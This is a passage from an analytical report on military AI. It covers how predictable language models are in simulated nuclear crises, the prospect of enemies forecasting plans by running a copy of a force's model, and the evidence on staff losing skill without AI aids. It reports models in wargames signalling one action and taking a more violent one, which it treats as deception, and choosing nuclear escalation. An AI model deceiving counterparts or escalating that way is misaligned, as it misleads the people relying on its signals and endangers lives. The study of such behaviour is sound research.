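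Only GPT-5.2's mean action changed much with a deadline. It rose from 78 points, about the level of a full conventional assault, to 200. Claude's rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

### How well the models forecast each other

Payne counted a forecast as accurate if it came within 50 points of what the opponent did, and a signal as honest if it came within 50 points of the model's own action.

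| | Average forecast error | Accurate forecasts | Forecasts at least 200 points too low | Signals that matched actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | 66% | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | 59% | 11% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | 51% | 8% | 50% |

The 50-point margin is generous at the lower levels of conflict. Twelve of the 30 actions, from sending all forces home to all-out conventional war, have scores from 0 to 100, so a forecast of 50 would count as accurate for any of them. Most nuclear actions are at least 100 points apart, so a forecaster had to name the right one.

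Payne does not compare the models' forecasts with a simple rule, such as predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. If the rule did as well as the models, their accuracy would show only that opponents usually repeated their last move. Payne found that the models described one another's character perceptively, but a good description did not always lead to a good forecast.

A few bad forecasts by Claude decided games. Of its roughly 190 forecasts, about 11 were at least 200 points too low. In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on turn 11 and expected GPT-5.2 to stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to strike major cities and won. For five turns of the contest over minerals, GPT-5.2 did exactly what it signalled. Claude forecast another conventional assault on the final turn, but GPT-5.2 used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

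A forecast based on the last five turns was least reliable when the opponent changed course, which happened rarely but mattered most. Because these changes were rare, a planner who judged Claude by its average error would still have thought it a good forecaster.

### Games against a copy

Payne does not report forecast accuracy separately for games between copies, so his published results do not show whether a model could anticipate itself better than it could anticipate a rival. Each model played only one such game:

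| | Length | First nuclear turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | 7 turns | Turn 4 |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | 40 turns | Turn 6 |
| Gemini against Gemini | 9 turns | Turn 1 |

Even separate accuracy figures would be hard to interpret. In GPT-5.2's game against itself, neither side went further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, so almost any cautious forecast would have been close. About 80 of GPT-5.2's 280 forecasts came from that game, which probably makes its overall average look better than it should.

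Claude's game against itself shows that copies of a model do not always make the same choices. One side, which was losing by 3.95 points on turn 5, threatened to strike major cities on turn 7 and went on to win. The other side made a much weaker nuclear threat on turn 7. The copies had different briefings and positions, so they had reason to act differently.

An enemy with a copy of the other side's model therefore gains most if it can show the copy the situation as that side sees it. Payne's models instead reasoned about the opponent from their own side of the crisis, even when the opponent was the same model. The program that beat KataGo used a better method, running KataGo's own network to predict its replies.

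### Bluffs, accidents and concessions

Payne treats a gap between signal and action as deception. Claude's signals matched its actions 84% of the time when it took low-level actions, but when it took one of the more serious nuclear actions, it usually went further than it had signalled. Payne notes that its opponents failed to adapt, although the pattern was visible in their records.

Some of this pattern may come from how Payne measured it. A difference of one step usually counts as a mismatch at the nuclear level but not at the conventional level. Sorting turns by how forceful the action was also tends to select turns where the action exceeded the signal.

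Accidents also make the results harder to interpret. In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled an action worth 725 points, a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, but the action carried out was worth 1,000. Payne reports that GPT-5.2 had chosen exactly what it signalled and that an accident raised the action to all-out nuclear war, yet he presents the mismatch as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint. GPT-5.2's choice was still far more violent than Gemini had forecast. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the accident rule produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose one.

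No model chose any of the eight actions that Payne classed as accommodation or withdrawal, which ranged from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices). Someone could reasonably call that a withdrawal too, so the finding depends partly on how Payne classified the actions.

An enemy who knew that a model never concedes could stop making threats meant to win concessions. But the refusal to concede may be due more to the game than to the models. The less forceful side lost territory, and several briefings warned that backing down would lead allies to defect or rivals to attack. Payne could test this by changing the rules so that both sides gained from a settlement.

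Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* that the models' training also contributed. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. If this explanation is right, models from different companies would share the habit because they learned from the same texts. Panda and Reddie call it plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data.

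They also object to treating such games as evidence about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. That objection is sound, but the games can still show how predictable the models are.

### Steady habits and sudden changes

Some of the models' behavior was consistent across very different crises. The median of Claude's highest action in each game was about 850 points, a threat against major cities, whether or not the game had a deadline, and Claude never started an all-out nuclear war. Payne also sees a resemblance to his earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games of cooperation and betrayal. In that study, OpenAI's models were highly cooperative, Google's were ruthless and Anthropic's were flexible. The earlier study used older versions of the models, so if the resemblance is real, an enemy could learn something useful even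 from an outdated copy.

GPT-5.2 is the best counterexample. Its opponents saw it act with restraint, expected it to keep doing so, and lost. An enemy who had studied it only in slow crises would have made the same mistake.

Yet the change was fairly regular. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in all eight of its deadline games, compared with one of six without a deadline (counting both sides of its game against itself). With only eight games, the true rate could be as low as about 69%. But an opponent who had run those scenarios many times with a copy of the model would have expected nuclear use at some point, though they might not have predicted the turn. Payne gave the models a memory of only the current game, so they could not learn this from earlier ones.

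A change of context more easily misleads an enemy who extrapolates from past behaviour than one who can run the commander's model on the new situation. To do that, the enemy has to know what has changed. Suppose a commander tells the planning software that a bridge must fall before reinforcements arrive on Friday. An enemy who has the same model but does not know about the deadline may run it on a different problem from the one the commander is solving.

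Newer models may behave differently. Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the three models he tested, and by August 2026 other researchers were testing later Claude and Gemini models on nuclear decisions. He wrote that some follow-up work was under way, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tournament with newer models.

### Whether different models give the same answer

If most models recommended the same action, an enemy could use any of them to predict its opponent's moves. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight American and Chinese models to choose from fixed lists of options in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country and the framing to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

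The models differed most in decisions about escalation, where they could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. In these decisions, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed detectably in their mix of answers. Ten pairs differed detectably on arms control, and five on stopping another country's nuclear programme. No pair differed detectably on whether a country should seek its own nuclear weapons.

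Those last results do not prove that the models answer alike on these subjects. The researchers wrote only 25 scenarios for each, compared with 76 for escalation, and having fewer scenarios makes a real difference harder to detect. Even a detectable difference may not matter much to an enemy. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for the Chinese model GLM. An enemy who always predicted a non-nuclear answer would therefore have been right at least 77% of the time, whichever model they faced.

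The models also shared some tendencies. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. An enemy could learn a tendency like this from a public model, even without knowing which model its opponent used.

In other respects, an enemy could predict a force's decisions much better if it knew which model the force used. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated conflicts run with three older models. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini-2.5. A force could therefore make itself harder to predict by hiding which model it uses or by switching between models. The Pentagon, however, has announced the suppliers for its GenAI.mil portal, so an enemy has fewer models to consider.

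Similar answers are dangerous mainly when they are wrong in the same way. Jensen and colleagues could not measure this, because their scenarios have no correct answers. Payne's tournament hints at some shared errors. After an accident, no model told its opponent that the escalation had been unintended, although the prompts included this as something to consider. The models also took their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. If other models do the same, a stray missile could lead any of them to recommend retaliation. But three models in one game are weak evidence of a general weakness, and Payne did not test whether anyone could exploit it.

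### Varying answers and choosing at random

Language models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt, so an enemy with a copy of the model and the exact prompt still cannot always predict its answer. In Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios, all five of a model's answers agreed for 43% of prompts, and at least four agreed for 67%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often one run would predict another. When all five answers agree, every pair of runs matches. When exactly four agree, 6 of the 10 pairs match, and when no more than three agree, at most 4 of the 10 do. The average is therefore at least 0.43 + 0.24 × 0.6, or 57%, and at most 0.13 higher, or about 71%. Someone who always guessed that Gemini would recommend no escalation would have been right 58% of the time without a copy of the model.

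An enemy could improve on 57% to 71% by running the copy many times and betting on its most common answer. But this estimate depends on the enemy having the exact prompt, which it rarely would in war. Jensen and colleagues cite work by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt changed the models' decisions. They also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. An enemy who guessed the situation correctly but described it in different words might therefore still get the wrong forecast.

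A language model's answers vary according to the probability it assigns to each as a response to the prompt. This variation is not a mixed strategy, because those probabilities are not chosen to protect against an informed enemy.

Gemini played erratically but won only 4 of its 12 games against the other models. Its signals matched its actions only half the time, and in 29% of turns its reasoning described unpredictability as a strategy, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. Some of this unpredictability was role-play, because Payne's briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested whether a model could randomise in the right proportions when a game required it.

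A headquarters does not need the model to have this ability, because officers can draw lots among its plans. They may even want its answers to vary less. They can set the model to repeat its most likely answer nearly every time, which makes its advice easier to test before a war. But an enemy who has the same model and a good idea of the prompt can then forecast that advice more easily.

### Putting a copy in the enemy's hands

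None of these experiments had one side use a copy of the other side's model to predict its plan. Researchers could start testing this with the records that Payne has published online. For each turn, they could give a fresh copy of the model the same briefing and history that the original player had, and count how often it chose the same action. If the copy predicted actions no better than the rival model's forecast, or than the rule that opponents repeat their last move, having it would give little advantage.

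The next step would be to play games in which one side plans with a model and its opponent forecasts each move with a copy of that model, a different model or a human analyst. By normal statistical standards, researchers would need about 170 games with each forecaster to tell a 65% win rate from a 50% one. That is about eight times as many games as in Payne's whole tournament, but the software could play most of them without people.

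Payne's rules would need to change because they reward whichever side acts more forcefully. The best reply is so often to escalate further that an accurate forecast is less useful. A better game would have several targets or routes, so that the right defence against one plan would fail against another.

Researchers could then hide the planner's secret intelligence and exact instructions from the copy. If the copy still predicted the plans well, any force that used a commercial model would be exposed, since its enemies could use the same one. If the predictions became useless, ordinary secrecy would offer good protection. For comparison, the test should also have analysts try to predict plans written by human staffs they have studied.

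## Loss of skill: navigation in the US Navy, and people whose AI aid is taken away

If an enemy learned to predict a force's planning software, the force could switch the software off, but only if its staff could still write a plan without it. No armed force has published measurements of how well officers plan after years of working with AI. The closest evidence comes from naval officers whose classroom training the US Navy cut, doctors who worked without a detection aid after getting used to one, and programmers who learned a new tool with a chatbot's help.

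### The Navy's discs and the collisions of 2017

Until 2003, new officers bound for the US Navy's surface ships spent several months in a classroom in Newport, Rhode Island, before going to sea. The Navy then replaced the course with a packet of computer discs. Officers were to work through the discs aboard ship when their duties allowed, and learn the rest from more experienced officers on the bridge. This saved money and got officers to their ships sooner. The Navy brought back a shorter classroom course in 2012.

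Two US Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships in the summer of 2017. On 17 June the Fitzgerald crossed the path of a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August the John S. McCain swung into the path of a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. In early 2018 the Navy tested 164 junior officers already qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. Defense News reported that the test raised no concerns about 27 officers, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. Many struggled with radar and with the rules for avoiding other ships.

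That is a poor result for people who already held the qualification, but without scores from before 2003 it does not show that the discs made officers worse. Most of those tested had joined after the classroom course returned, so the discs could have affected them only indirectly, through the officers who taught them on the bridge, some of whom had learned from discs.

The discs also replaced teachers, while officers still had to handle the ship themselves. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens when people never properly learn a skill than when a machine takes over the task.

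### What happened on the McCain's bridge

The fullest account of the second collision is *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The Navy had installed touch-screen controls for steering and speed on the ship about a year earlier. Shortly before the collision, the captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both and ordered him to pass speed control to a sailor at the next console. The crew unknowingly moved steering to that console too. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the other console.

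The transfer also returned the rudder to the centre, and the ship began turning left. The captain ordered less speed. The screen controlled the two propellers separately unless someone had linked them. The sailor at first slowed only the left one, which made the ship turn left faster. The ship collided about three minutes after the crew lost track of the steering.

The board found that the design of the screens made such mistakes more likely. The crew was also steering in a backup mode, which the captain preferred because it seemed more direct. That mode removed one of the computer's safeguards, so one console could take over the steering from another without anyone's agreement.

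But the board mainly blamed the Navy's poor oversight, which had left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. Some sailors on watch were on loan from a cruiser with different controls. The people on the bridge had slept about five hours on average in the previous day.

Lost skill is hard to separate from overwork. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2017 that 37% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired. It also cited a 2014 Navy study in which sailors were on duty for 108 hours a week. Crews on that schedule make more mistakes because they are tired, and they have little time to practise.

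The Fitzgerald collision is better evidence of weak seamanship because it can't be blamed on a confusing screen. In its 2020 report, the board blamed the bridge team for not acting early, as the rules required, to keep clear of the other ship. But it also listed the Navy's scheduling and handling of fatigue among the contributing causes, along with training.

In 2019 the Navy said it would replace the touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones, which crews had overwhelmingly asked for. With physical levers, a sailor can feel whether both throttles have moved together. The change corrects a bad design and would have been worth making even for expert crews. To improve skill, the Navy lengthened its courses, added simulator time and began checking officers' ship-handling at several points in their careers.

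In 2015, two years before the collisions, the Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars), which it had dropped years earlier. It did so mainly because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. Celestial navigation would not have helped either destroyer, since both crews knew where their own ships were.

### Doctors who worked without their AI aid

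In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Detection software marks suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after.

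The share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on how clinicians perform without AI after using it.

The main objection is that the researchers did not randomise the study. Patients in the later period may have differed from those in the earlier one, or something else may have changed with the season. In the later period, even doctors using the software found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months before. Either the software did not help them or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the later patients had fewer, part of the fall to 22.4% was not due to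 loss of skill.

A Norwegian trial looked for the same loss of skill in more procedures and did not find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors had the AI software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

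| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed detectably from its rate before. But the software had not raised the experienced doctors' detection rate at all, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked it and made little use of it. If so, their result is weak evidence that doctors who do rely on an aid keep their skill when it is removed.

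The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The Norwegian trial's confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish study estimates that exposure to AI cut the odds of detection by 11% to 47%, and the Norwegian range runs from a 24% cut to a 12% rise, so a cut of about 20% would fit both.

Timing may explain the rest. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some patients while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. Pedersen and colleagues think that any loss of skill may fade once the aid is gone. They cite an experiment in which doctors looked at less of the screen when the software was on, so the problem may be a habit of waiting for the marker, which a doctor can unlearn. If so, soldiers who lost an aid would perform worse at first but could recover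 over a long war. The trial averages results over months, so a bad first week would hardly show in it.

### Programmers who learned with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial on learning a new skill. They gave 52 programmers, most of them junior, up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half had access to a chatbot that could write the full, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

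The programmers who had the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who worked by hand averaged 67%. The chatbot users' average was therefore about a quarter lower. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, describes it as 17% lower, but 17 is the gap in percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone supervising a machine needs most. The chatbot users finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

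Scores among the chatbot users varied widely with how they used it. The researchers watched recordings of the sessions and sorted 24 of these users into two groups. Twelve had relied on the chatbot to write or repair their code, and they averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve had asked it to explain things, some after it had written the code, and they averaged about 69%, slightly above the average for people without a chatbot. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn. However, participants chose their own way of working, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers to begin with.

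The main objection to the trial is that people took the quiz minutes after the task, and those who scored badly might have caught up within a week of using the library. The groups were also small and unevenly matched. Six of the people who worked by hand had full marks on a preliminary test of related knowledge, compared with three of the chatbot users. Finally, the researchers told everyone to work as fast as they could, which encourages people to hand the whole task to the chatbot. The trial is therefore a poor guide to a well-run training course, though its results may apply to a busy headquarters.

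### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors had a skill before they used the software, whereas the programmers were trying to learn one. This difference affects how a force should train its planners. An experienced planner who has gone rusty may need a few days' practice, but one who has never written a plan alone has to learn how from the start.

Learning with AI does not always leave people worse off. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. The study included only six doctors, so one gifted trainee could account for much of the difference.

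*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without AI, let them practise with AI help on request, and tested them again without it. Weaker progress was linked more to help that replaced people's own reasoning than to the number of requests. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming website, found slower skill growth among ordinary users whose practice showed more signs of AI use, but no such link among users connected to two elite competitions. Both findings are correlations, but they fit the split among Shen and Tamkin's chatbot users.

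A failure to acquire skill is also harder to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use show how people apply skills they already have, but much less about whether newcomers are developing any. It does not claim that AI has been shown to erode learning on a large scale.

Suppose a planning staff replaces a tenth of its members each year with officers who have only planned with software. After three years, 27% of the staff would never have written a plan unaided, and after ten years 65%. In the early years, the veterans would catch most of the software's mistakes and the staff's results would look excellent. By the time results got worse, many of the people who could have taught the others would have left.

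### Smaller staffs and where their experts come from

Emelia Probasco, a researcher at CSET and a former surface warfare officer, examines how the military's growing use of AI could affect human judgement, in training as well as in operations, in her Foreign Affairs essay *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026). The danger is greatest where forces use AI as a reason to cut staff, because the posts that software can most easily fill are often those in which junior officers learn.

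Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a similar case from the writings of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Clausewitz thought that good commanders could understand a confused situation at a glance. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that this ability comes from practice and needs experience to sustain it, so an officer who defers to software loses the means of developing it. Their argument is theoretical, and the ability they describe would be hard to measure.

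Cutting junior posts also leaves a force with fewer people from whom to choose its experts. Suppose a headquarters has 40 junior planners who each serve for two years, so that 20 finish every year. If it needs four new senior planners a year, it can promote the best fifth. If it cuts the junior posts to 10, only five finish each year and it has to promote four of them. Even if the software did not worsen each officer's training, the senior planners would on average be less able.

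There is still a serious case for cutting headquarters staff. American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures* (2025) argues that each person added to a headquarters now contributes less than the last. If so, headquarters could cut some posts without losing much, even if AI did not replace them.

In *The Machine Staff*, the War on the Rocks article on the Nellis program, Richards and Arrington (2026) propose cutting staff selectively. They would cut most deeply among people who produce information and least among those with the experience to challenge it, leaving a smaller staff with more expertise per officer. They accept that a small staff copes badly with a broken network or the loss of a section chief, and that people who stop planning without machines may lose the ability to do so. They want the Pentagon to try the design in one headquarters first.

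Their proposal depends on whether officers can learn to challenge information without having produced any. A captain who spends six months reconciling fuel reports learns which units report late and which exaggerate. Similarly, Denzel argues in War on the Rocks that, before AI, the work of drafting a plan forced planners to dwell on its difficulties. But some staff work, such as reformatting slides, doesn't make anyone a better planner, and Richards and Arrington observe that staffs spend much of their time collecting data and assembling briefings, which requires no judgement.

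Both sides could be right about different tasks, and an experiment could show which side is right about a given task. A headquarters could have some junior officers compile estimates by hand for six months while others, chosen at random, reviewed the software's estimates. It could then give both groups estimates with planted errors and count how many errors each group found. If the reviewers found as many, the force could safely automate the compiling. The pilot that Richards and Arrington suggest would be a good place to try this.

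### How often the aid disappears

Losing a skill does not always matter. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and this has not made bridges worse. In Just Security's *AI’s Hidden National Security Cost*, a former Pentagon official warns that chatbots may weaken critical thinking, but accepts that some skills are safe to give up and says that policymakers should work out which. Whether the loss of a particular skill matters depends on how often the aid will be missing and how much worse people will do without it.

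In war, enemies disable the aids that soldiers rely on. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Russian jamming had cut the success rate of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, to below 10% in Ukraine, and that Ukrainian forces had stopped using it. Hamas destroyed the communications behind Israel's border barrier within minutes of attacking.

Average reliability is a bad guide to this risk because an enemy will generally try to disable a system when its owner most needs it. Israel finished the barrier about 670 days before the attack on 7 October. If it had worked every day until then, it would have been available more than 99.8% of the time. An engineer might reasonably ignore a failure rate that low if failures came at random, but Hamas chose when to attack.

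A government can also take away its own forces' tools. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which was using Anthropic's Claude models, insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let them be used for mass surveillance of US citizens or in lethal autonomous weapons. According to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and removed its products from national security systems, and Anthropic's attempts to overturn the ban have had mixed results. The order did not take effect immediately. The war with Iran began within days, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command was using Claude in the operation.

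The dispute is weak evidence that staffs will be left without AI, because other companies' models were available. Users would mainly have lost their knowledge of how Claude tends to go wrong. They can lose that knowledge even without a ban, since generative models change constantly, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. After a change of supplier, an officer can still spot a bad fuel estimate if she understands fuel consumption, but not if she has only learned that the old model underestimated fuel.

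The objection also fails when people need the skill to check the software's work. A planner who never writes a plan alone still has to judge the software's plans every day. Slide-rule arithmetic is different, because calculators are almost never wrong and nobody is trying to make them give wrong answers.

### How the risks multiply

Weak checking does more damage when an enemy has found a way to make the system fail. If every wrong output causes harm when someone acts on it, the share of outputs that lead to harm is the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that people miss.

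| | System's error rate | Errors that people miss | Harmful errors accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff, no exploitation | 3% | 40% | 1.2% |
| Deskilled staff, no exploitation | 3% | 70% | 2.1% |
| Skilled staff, enemy exploits the system | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Deskilled staff, enemy exploits the system | 20% | 70% | 14% |

Deskilling alone adds 0.9 percentage points to the original 1.2%, and exploitation alone adds 6.8. Together they raise the total to 14%, because the deskilled staff miss a larger share of a much larger number of errors. Adding the two effects separately would give only 8.9%.

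The same calculation shows why a force might neglect training. Restoring the staff's skill would prevent 9 harmful errors per 1,000 recommendations in quiet conditions, and 60 against an enemy who was exploiting the system. An exercise without such an enemy would measure only the smaller benefit, and a budget officer might reasonably decide that preventing 9 errors was not worth the cost of the training.

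Whether the system is worth having can also depend on the combination. If a staff working without the system made harmful errors in 10% of cases, adding it would reduce those errors in the first three rows of the table and increase them in the last.

The table's rise in missed errors, from 40% to 70%, is steeper than the best evidence supports. In the programming trial, the share of quiz marks that people lost rose from 33% to 50%, an increase of half. The same increase would take the table's missed errors from 40% to 60% and bring the last row to 12%. A quiz on a programming library is weak evidence about a targeting cell, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figure.

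The sum also uses the same miss rate for errors the enemy causes as for ordinary ones. An enemy would prefer errors that look right, as KataGo's losing positions did. The skilled staff might then miss 60% of them, which would raise the third row from 8% to 12%. But staff who saw one output in five fail would probably become suspicious, and if they then missed only 20% of the errors, the third row would fall to 4%. The result depends heavily on how soon people learn that an output was wrong.

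### Drills without the system

Forces can practise for software outages and for software errors, but the two need different drills. A headquarters can prepare for an outage by switching the software off and writing a plan with maps, radios and paper. Staff keep up their ability to catch errors through drills in which the software stays on and mistakes are planted in its output. A staff that is very good at the first drill could still approve faulty plans when the software is running.

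Frequent practice is not enough if it is the wrong kind, as the Patriot crews' training in fast reactions showed. Testing matters too, because people who use AI may not notice that they are getting worse. Defense One cites a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. The naval officers tested in 2018 were already qualified, and only a separate test revealed how many of them had weaknesses.

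Woessner (2025), in *A Guide to Collaborating With AI in the Military Classroom*, would start with officers' education, letting students use AI but periodically testing their reading, writing and reasoning without it, so that they have a reason to learn the material. At the Army War College, he noticed that students who readily questioned their classmates deferred to a chatbot on controversial subjects. This is one teacher's impression, but it suggests that even mid-career officers need practice reasoning without AI. Woessner is responding to James Lacey of Marine Corps University, who thinks that colleges should embrace the tools fully because they can sharpen critical thinking. The programming trial gives both views some support, since half of the chatbot users learned as much as people without one.

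Suppose a staff works 250 days a year, runs an outage drill with its software off one day a month, and gets half as much done on those days. By this rough estimate, it loses the equivalent of six working days, or 2.4% of its yearly output. The drills also need umpires, realistic scenarios and senior officers' time, so the full burden would be higher. In wartime, a commander would be right to refuse to switch off a working system in the middle of an operation.

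A headquarters could instead have a tenth of its planners work by hand at all times and rotate everyone through that group. If they worked at half speed, this would reduce output by about 5%, twice the reduction from the monthly drill. Each planner would get about five weeks of unaided work a year, and the practice could continue during a war. The headquarters would also have some plans that an enemy could not predict by running the software, and it could compare these with the software's recommendations when those seemed odd.

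The Norwegian doctors in the colonoscopy studies showed no clear loss of skill after months of using the software, which suggests that experienced people might need only occasional refreshers. New officers should probably learn to plan without software before they rely on it, although this would delay their usefulness by weeks or months. In 2003 the Navy instead sent new officers to sea sooner and had them train aboard their ships. In 2019, even after the collisions, the Government Accountability Office had to urge the Navy to evaluate whether its new training was working.
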